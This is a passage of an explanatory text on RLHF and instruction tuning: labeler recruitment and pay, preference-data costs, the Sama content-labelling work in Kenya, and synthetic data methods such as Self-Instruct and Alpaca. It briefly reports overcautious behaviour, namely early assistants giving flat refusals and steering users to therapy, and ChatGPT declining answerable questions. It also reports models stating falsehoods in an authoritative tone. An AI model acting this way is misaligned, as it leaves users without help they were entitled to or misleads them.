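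Anthropic reported a very different result in April 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF made the small models much worse at standard tests. The two largest did better than their base models when the prompt had no examples, and equally well when it included some. The team called this improvement an "alignment bonus". Anthropic used no pretraining text to protect the models' abilities, and its KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's. It started RLHF from a model trained through context distillation to respond as if it had been given Anthropic's long prompt, rather than from one fine-tuned on demonstrations.

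The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not test SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT had its largest losses. The only test in both sets was HellaSwag, on which both companies' largest models improved. Anthropic's other tests were mostly multiple choice, and the one that showed no gain was TriviaQA, where a model has to write its own answer. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Anthropic collected almost all of its comparisons on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so its reward models were less suited to judging responses from small models. Listing the options in multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

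RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the scores of Anthropic's largest model on Python problems, even though the training contained hardly any code. The gain was modest, and giving the original code model a better prompt raised scores slightly more.

The alignment tax has not disappeared. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) applied RLHF to Llama 3 8B with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, and measured a tax of 12–16%. The model's score for following exact instructions also fell from 59.6 to 47.0. When trained with an objective that made more cautious updates, the same model scored 55.6 and kept more of its other abilities. The size of the tax therefore depends on the training method as well as the model.

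### Training for harmlessness

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic trained its assistant to be harmless as well as helpful. Crowdworkers talked to the models and saw two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted strongly. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the reply that was better on the other. Larger reward models did better when trained on a mixture of the two. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

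Some early assistants recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The Anthropic team blamed this on the data. Flat refusals scored well for harmlessness and were easier to learn than helpful answers. Crowdworkers also steered conversations about harmful requests towards the worse reply, so the data contained few examples of a good response, such as explaining the problem and talking the user out of it. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

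### Forty labelers and a waiting list

InstructGPT followed the intentions of a small group of people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for agreement with their own judgements of roughly 75% or more, so they chose labelers partly for thinking as they did. The researchers also wrote the labelers' instructions and decided unclear cases in a chat room.

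Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters of them were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree.

Even these labelers disagreed fairly often. Two of them made the same choice about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. If every pair of responses were equally contentious, labelers would split about 84 to 16 on each. OpenAI usually paid for only one person's judgement of each prompt, so the training data could not be used to tell which prompts divided people.

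RLHF can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose that labelers prefer answer A to answer B by 60% to 40%, and that the starting model is equally likely to write either. The Bradley-Terry score gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, and leaving the pretraining term aside, the ideal policy would have odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{0.405/0.02} = 1.5^{50} \approx 640 \text{ million}$$

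in favour of A. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction, and the 40% who preferred B would rarely see their answer.

To check whether InstructGPT suited only its own labelers, the team hired others who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time. The team also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

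The test with new labelers showed that InstructGPT had not merely picked up the quirks of 40 individuals. But the new labelers came from the same companies as the original ones and did the same paid job for OpenAI, so the test shows little about people elsewhere. It also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, which often failed to answer at all. People with very different values could all prefer InstructGPT in that comparison and still disagree about which of two competent answers is better.

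Customers shaped the model through their prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards people in the company's networks. Customers' aims can also differ from those of the people who use their products. A customer might want a model that keeps users on a website for as long as possible. Labelers could not see where a response would appear. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think one model cannot satisfy everyone. They suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though these would still affect people outside those groups.

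Anthropic gave its workers more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It checked the quality of their writing but not whether their choices matched its own, and its researchers later agreed with them only about 63% of the time. This gave the researchers less power but did not represent many more people, since at one stage about 20 workers in the United States had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic told workers to reward honesty, but they often preferred responses with broken web links.

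### Where a model's values come from

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of training shape the opinions a model expresses. It followed four base models through post-training, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model, became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral.

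Training on comparisons usually changed these positions less. In a popular preference dataset, the preferred and rejected responses tended to express similar values, so there was little to learn from the difference, although one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points with that dataset. When Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons whose two responses took opposing positions, the models' positions did move. These results suggest that the labelers' demonstrations may have affected InstructGPT's opinions more than their rankings did, although nobody tested this directly.

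Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions. On the questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data. This happened with supervised fine-tuning and with methods based on comparisons or rewards. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

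Removing a preference could be harder than creating one. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought the models back to the middle, but training on balanced comparisons barely moved them. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to mathematics problems, the small models also picked up some of its political and religious leanings.

The scores that a policy learns from depend on pretraining as well as on labelers' choices, because a reward model starts as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian (2026) found that ten leading reward models differed in their values according to their base model. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. The difference remained when both kinds learned from the same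 comparisons.

Instruction tuning can push different models towards different values. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on situations where a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to cover one's hair before going out with a family in Afghanistan. The instruction-tuned Llama chose personal preference much more often than its base version did, while Mistral moved strongly towards custom after tuning. Models could match the majority's choice in a survey of people from five countries, but they were poor at reproducing how divided those people were, with a best correlation of 0.24.

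### ChatGPT

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected data. ChatGPT was fine-tuned from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's because ChatGPT was built for conversation. Labelers, whom OpenAI now called AI trainers, wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. They could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into the same format. For the comparisons, it randomly selected messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then trained with PPO and repeated the process several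 times. ChatGPT was also supposed to challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests, which InstructGPT had done badly or not at all. OpenAI's announcement included no measurements of either behavior.

OpenAI listed faults in ChatGPT and traced several to its training. The model was wordy, partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. It sometimes wrote convincing nonsense. OpenAI found this hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.

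Demonstrations added to that problem because the right answer for a model depends on what it has learned, while a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. Writing down a fact the model never learned trains it to state things it has no basis for, and admitting ignorance of something it did learn trains it to withhold a correct answer.

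## What human feedback costs and who provides it

InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings came from about 40 contractors. Developers who later copied the method usually bought the work from data vendors, companies that recruit labelers and deliver their labels in batches. Lambert, who has bought such data, calls collecting it one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he writes, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

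### Where the money goes

The buyer first has to find a vendor with available workers. Demand for good labelers exceeds supply, so vendors favour customers with large budgets and famous brands, and a newcomer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. According to Lambert, some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

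The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions for labelers, which set priorities and explain how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that companies normally never release such documents. Outsiders therefore can't compare what labelers were told to reward with what the finished model does.

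Vendors usually deliver labels weekly. Lambert gives the example of a small contract that costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer trains on each batch, looks for problems and sends back corrections, and much of this early work is thrown away. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A buyer whose training software isn't ready can't tell in time whether a batch is any good, and has to keep paying for the rest. Postponing a contract is also hard, because vendors schedule their mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that no final model used.

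Discarding batches raises the effective price of the labels a buyer keeps. If a buyer pays the same amount each week for six weeks and discards the labels from the first two, each remaining label costs 1.5 times the quoted price.

Comparisons also go out of date, which demonstrations mostly don't. A good answer to a prompt stays good when the developer switches to a new base model. But a comparison trains the reward model on two particular responses, and as the policy changes, its responses look less and less like them. Developers therefore prefer "on-policy" comparisons, in which labelers judge the outputs of the current model or a close relative. They train on these, generate new outputs and pay for another round. Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 such rounds. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, but companies that can afford it tend to collect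 it, which suggests that it matters.

### What a comparison costs

The video-clip comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected in 2017 cost about 0.7 cents each in labour. In the April 2025 version of his book, Lambert puts the price of a human comparison of text at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of a comparison by a model at less than a cent. Reading time probably explains much of the difference between the 2017 and 2025 human prices. A pair of clips took a few seconds to judge, while two long answers to a medical question can take many minutes to read and check.

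Lambert's prices give a rough idea of what it would cost to rank InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts, but the total depends on whether the price applies to a whole ranking or to each of the 6 to 36 comparisons in it.

| Assumed price | Units | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per ranked prompt | 33,207 | $33,000 |
| $10 per ranked prompt | 33,207 | $332,000 |
| $1 per comparison, if every ranking had four responses | 199,242 | $199,000 |
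| $1 per comparison, if every ranking had nine responses | 1,195,452 | $1.2 million |

The first figure is surely too low, since the labelers also rated every response and answered a list of questions about it. The last is too high, because ranking nine responses together takes much less reading than judging 36 separate pairs. A few hundred thousand dollars seems a reasonable guess at these prices. This leaves out the 12,725 demonstrations, the labelers' work on the tests and the researchers' time. OpenAI may also have paid quite different prices in 2021 and 2022.

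Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons between two responses for Llama 2, released in July 2023, which is 43 times as many separate judgements as InstructGPT's labelers made for the reward model. They would have cost $1.4 million at $1 each, or $14 million at $10 each. At the same prices, a $500,000 contract would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. A large technology company can easily pay such sums, but few universities can. Lambert says that many new teams skip human data altogether.

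### Volunteers, employees and a small commission

Some groups looked for cheaper human data in 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these efforts, in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations on a website. The project split the work into small tasks: writing an opening prompt, replying as the user or the assistant, labelling a message for quality or spam, and ranking several replies. Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards, with more points for assistant replies because these often took some research. Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", of the users with the most complaints against them.

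The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. Even at a dollar per task, the work would have cost more than Lambert's vendor contract. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 5% of them synthetic. But unpaid volunteers are hard to direct, and writing opening prompts was so popular that the project had to hold a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 contained only the opening prompt, and only 10,968 were complete.

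The volunteers were no more representative than OpenAI's contractors. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% said they were male, and the median age was 26. A few very active users wrote a large share of the data. Most messages were in English or Spanish. Spanish was common because well-known people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community had publicized the project.

OpenAssistant also provides some evidence that labelers should judge the model's own outputs. Its volunteers ranked replies written by people, because the project already needed those rankings to check quality. Kilcher and colleagues trained reward models on the rankings and applied RLHF to a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's rating in one comparison of chatbots rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and other results barely changed. OpenAI had found much more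 consistent gains. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference is partly due to their use of rankings of human-written replies, but they had not yet tested this by ranking their own models' outputs.

The software company Databricks had its own staff write the training data for Dolly 2.0. It had trained its first Dolly model on ChatGPT's output. Such text was cheap (a Stanford team had generated the 52,000 examples in Alpaca for under $500), but OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competing products. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes how management then asked 5,000 employees to write prompts and responses, and made the task a game. They wrote about 15,000 pairs, or three per employee, for Dolly 2.0, which other companies could use commercially.

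Databricks let its employees write in eight categories, seven of them taken from the InstructGPT paper. Employees could copy from Wikipedia for some categories but from no other website, and Databricks told them not to use generative AI. The company kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish, and admitted that this may have made the work less rigorous. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that the writers were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

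Hugging Face's *No Robots*, also from 2023, is a set of 10,000 prompts and responses by paid writers. Lambert, who worked on it, says his team commissioned it the same way large AI companies buy their data. Nearly half of the examples ask for new text such as a story, and 350 involve programming. The set is only in English, and its documentation has empty sections where it should explain who wrote the data and how. Hugging Face warns that popular tests may underrate models trained on the set, because GPT-4 grades those tests and tends to favour models trained on the output of GPT models.

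| Dataset | Writers | Size | Rankings | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 161,443 messages | Of replies written mostly by people | Allowed |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | About 15,000 pairs | None | Allowed |
| No Robots | Paid annotators | 10,000 examples | None | Not allowed |

All three provided demonstrations, which other developers could reuse for years, but none provided the fresh comparisons of a particular model's outputs that developers have to keep buying.

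A company with a popular product can collect some feedback from its users. Lambert's examples are ChatGPT showing two answers and asking which is better, and buttons for marking a response as good or bad. Companies sometimes train on this feedback and sometimes use it only to test new versions. It costs little and is always about current models, but users follow no guidelines and may not read the answers closely.

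### Labelling toxic text in Nairobi

The best-known reporting on the people behind ChatGPT is about workers who labelled toxic text, rather than those who ranked answers. In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) found that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company, from November 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled those that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a separate model to detect such text, and built it into ChatGPT to catch toxic outputs before users saw them. OpenAI also used the work to help remove toxic text from training data.

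As far as this reporting shows, Sama's Kenyan workers did not write demonstrations or compare responses. They labeled text to train a filter that would block harmful content, which meant reading graphic accounts of child abuse, murder, torture and self-harm all day. The contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote demonstrations and compared responses to train InstructGPT, saw mostly ordinary customer requests.

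Around three dozen people worked on the project, in three teams. Perrigo reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four of the workers, all anonymously. The companies disputed several of his findings:

| | TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

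Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also covered its premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. By TIME's figures, this comes to 45 to 75 cents per passage, of which the lowest-paid workers took home 5 to 8 cents. By Sama's figures, OpenAI paid about $1.61 per passage and the worker got at least 19 cents. The price a developer pays for a label is therefore a poor guide to what the labeler earns.

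All four workers said that the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of abuse and called the experience torture. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. The evidence on pay is fairly strong because documents support it. On counselling, the four workers' accounts conflict with the company's, though four is a substantial share of such a small group.

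Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said this was because OpenAI had asked for some illegal categories of images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers had instead cited a TIME article about Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Most workers moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. The three contracts had been worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI said it paid about $150,000.

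### From general labelers to paid experts

Early vendors needed many people who could write clearly and follow instructions. As models got better at ordinary writing, this work lost some of its value. Lambert reports that models now write most instruction data better than people can at scale, but that leading companies still see human comparisons as a competitive advantage. These companies also pay people to write prompts and to work on problems that are hard for the best models. Such problems often require professional training.

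科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), attributes the demand to the limits of automatic checking. A program can test whether computer code runs, so models can improve at programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what makes a piece of work in their field good. A grader can apply a rubric to any number of new responses, so it is more reusable than a single comparison.

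Mercor, one of the main companies in this market, began in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI interviews to match foreign engineers with technology companies. It changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for professionals to produce training data. In 2025, investors valued it at $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

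PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised pay of $400 an hour for attorneys, about 300 times the lowest wage that Perrigo found in Nairobi. But an advertised rate doesn't indicate how many hours of work a person will get. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workers include people who recently lost corporate jobs, writers without enough work and new graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them cannot easily refuse an offer.

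A worker who goes by Katya in 科技迷M's account lost her content marketing work to AI and answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her for Mercor, and she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for a client whose name they never learned. Each task took hours. She liked the work and the pay, and she had been saving for the deposit on a flat. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. Mercor next wrote to her on a Sunday evening. The introductory call was 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

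Other companies have cut staff at short notice. Scale AI laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors in July 2025, a month after Meta bought 49% of the company. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists.

### Employment status and monitoring

Most of these people are freelancers, so a vendor can end their work without notice and generally owes them no minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. A former worker sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024, and another sued Surge AI, one of its largest competitors, there in May 2025. Both argued that the law required the companies to treat them as employees rather than independent contractors. The answer depends largely on how much control a company has over the work. Freelancers are supposed to decide how they do their work,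 but labelers often follow long instructions, work under time limits and can lose access to a platform without explanation.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, waiting for tasks and unclear evaluation standards among the complaints of data workers in the United States. The Communications Workers of America is a union and has an interest in finding such problems, but the report also acknowledges that workers value the job's flexibility, which some might lose if they became employees.

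More than 900,000 freelancers produce training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google on Scale AI's freelance platform, Outlier, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about the platform in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleged that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers also have to send identity documents and videos of their faces to another company. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and were repeated without explanation.

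Vendors do have a reason to check who is working and how. Customers pay for human judgement, and a labeler who pastes in a chatbot's answer gives them something they could have bought for less than a cent. Whether that justifies recording someone's work every few seconds is a separate question. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Popular AI (2026) noted a week later, in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

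## Instruction data written by models, from late 2022

Few universities could pay people to write demonstrations, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. In December 2022, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) described a much cheaper method, in which GPT-3, a base model, wrote instructions and answers and was then fine-tuned on them. Training data that a model writes or judges in place of a person is called synthetic data.

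### From 175 tasks to 52,445

People wrote only the seed tasks. The team and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175, each with an instruction and one worked example. One task is to write an email turning down a job offer.

The loop begins with a prompt that opens with "Come up with a series of tasks", lists eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and breaks off after "Task 9:". Six of the eight instructions come from the human seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output, which adds variety. Because GPT-3 predicts text, it is likely to continue the list with another task, and it may go on as far as Task 15.

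One instruction that GPT-3 wrote was "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels." To get an example of the task, the program first asks GPT-3 whether it is a classification task, meaning one with a short list of possible answers, and shows it 31 seed instructions marked yes or no. The answer here should be no. For tasks that aren't classification, GPT-3 writes an input first and then the output. Here it wrote "hello" as the input and "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2" as the output, which is correct.

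For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues reversed the order and had GPT-3 write the possible labels first, then an input to match each one. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same answer.

The last step is a filter. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual score is

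$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The vowel instruction has 12 words. Two invented instructions, arriving later, would fare like this:

| Later instruction | Words | Shared sequence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given a word, find out its length and its number of consonants. | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | Rejected |
| Count the vowels in a given word. | 7 | 2 | 0.21 | Kept |

The second is much closer in meaning to the original, but the filter only compares wording. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, outputs that repeated the input, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input.

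The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in fees to OpenAI. One of the researchers checked one example from each of 200 instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. Only 54% passed all three checks. GPT-3 wrote "The house on fire! go!" as an instruction and answered "What is your salary?" with computer code. The checking was also fairly lenient. One example listed as fully valid explains how to tie shoelaces and includes wrapping the lace around the shoe several times.

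### Why partly wrong data helped

Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with only the task's definition in the prompt:

| Model | Score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own data | 39.9 |
| First InstructGPT engine (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
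| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

Self-Instruct nearly tied with text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, so it roughly matched supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. On 252 new instructions about everyday uses such as email and social media, the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable answers about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001. Two later InstructGPT models did better than both.

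GPT-3's score of 6.8 also understates what it could do. It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop, and the test had no rule for cutting it off. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on the same benchmark. Much of the 33-point gain must therefore come from learning to answer the request and then stop.

This helps explain how GPT-3 could improve by training on data in which over 40% of the outputs were wrong. Most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, so nearly all of the data taught the model to respond to an instruction. But the errors differed from one another. Suppose a model trains on 100 answers to the same question, of which 58 are right and 42 are split evenly among 21 different mistakes. The loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 58% and each mistake 2%. If the model always picks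 its most likely output, as it did in these tests, it then gives the right answer every time.

That argument fails when the errors are systematic. If GPT-3 makes the same mistake in most of its answers to some kind of question, training on those answers will strengthen the mistake. The wrong answers did hurt performance. The team used text-davinci-003, OpenAI's best general model at the time, to rewrite all the outputs, and a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new version did 10% better. With the original data, adding instructions beyond 16,000 brought almost no improvement.

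### Alpaca and copying a stronger model

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 seed tasks but used the stronger model, text-davinci-003, to write both the instructions and the answers, 52,000 of each. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on this data. The data cost less than $500, and the training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison on short, single requests, judged by five of the researchers themselves, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

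In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 learned from its own output, so apart from the effect of the filter, training could only change which of its existing abilities it used by default. Alpaca instead learned from the output of a different model, text-davinci-003. Training a student model on a teacher model's output is called distillation. A stronger teacher's answers can include facts and methods that the student lacks, and they also reflect the teacher's own training. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so Alpaca's developers got some of the benefit of human comparisons without paying for any.

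Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, and did so more often than its teacher model. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

### Imitating style without the knowledge

Other groups soon trained models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. The developers of Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

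Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training them on more conversations didn't help.

The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterward. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When an imitation was asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, it gave an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss such errors.

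Imitation worked much better for a narrow skill. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions with short answers, in the style of a test called Natural Questions, and trained on those alone. These are the percentages of correct answers on the test:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

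ChatGPT scored 31. The scores in the table probably reflect format as well as knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, which favors models that have learned to answer in a few words over those that have learned to chat. Training on 6,000 questions seems unlikely to teach a model the answers to many others, so the trivia data probably helped LLaMA retrieve facts it had already learned in pretraining.

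That reading fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues, who think a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows. Using larger base models improved their results far more than adding imitation data did. They also warn that copying a more knowledgeable teacher may train the student to guess, a problem OpenAI had noticed with ChatGPT's human demonstrations. But they tested only supervised fine-tuning, on fairly small models, and apart from the trivia questions, they used general conversations not designed to teach particular skills.

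### Harder instructions and human-written answers

Two other projects from 2023 tried to improve the data. *WizardLM* started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. Each time, the program picked one of six operations at random. Five made an instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and the sixth replaced it with a rarer one on a related subject. The prompt limited additions to 10 to 20 words at a time so that the difficulty wouldn't jump. The program discarded an instruction if the answer to it was short and contained the word "sorry", a sign that ChatGPT couldn't handle it.

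This produced 250,000 instructions. The team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them. Human judges preferred the resulting model's answers 28.0% of the time and ChatGPT's 40.8% of the time. On the hardest prompts, they preferred the model's answers 42.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 35.0%. Given what Gudibande and colleagues found about human judges, this last result is weak evidence, since errors are hardest to spot in answers to hard questions.

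Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta took the opposite approach in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, using answers written by people and having a model write the instructions. Many web pages contain recipes, explanations and advice that could serve as good answers. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples to predict an instruction from its answer, then used it to write instructions for 502,000 passages from web pages. A second model, trained on the same examples to predict answers from instructions, rated each pair from 1 to 5.

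Adding more pairs didn't improve the models unless the team kept only the best-rated ones, about 42,000 after two rounds. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting 65-billion-parameter model to text-davinci-003 84% of the time, compared with 63% for LIMA, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples. Because people wrote the answers, this method avoided copying a stronger model's mistakes or breaking its owner's rules.

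### A student that surpassed its teacher

By 2024, large companies were using synthetic data for most of their instruction tuning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a 340-billion-parameter model whose post-training data was over 98% synthetic. People supplied only about 20,000 items, half as demonstrations and half to train a reward model.

The method resembles Self-Instruct on a larger scale. A model listed broad topics and subtopics, wrote questions about them, and made the questions more specific. A model also created conversations by playing both the user and the assistant. NVIDIA gave the simulated users distinct personalities and deleted their polite phrases, since real users rarely thank a chatbot. The reward model then scored the conversations, and NVIDIA dropped the low-scoring ones. The synthetic questions were still easier, on average, than those real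 people asked.

The first teacher was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which was much smaller than NVIDIA's student model and had a licence that allowed this use. The student surpassed it and became the teacher for the next round. Gudibande and colleagues had expected a teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit for a model trained to imitate it, but this student exceeded that limit. However, its base model was stronger than Mixtral's, and Gudibande and colleagues had recommended using stronger base models.

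The scores after each stage show what the synthetic data changed:

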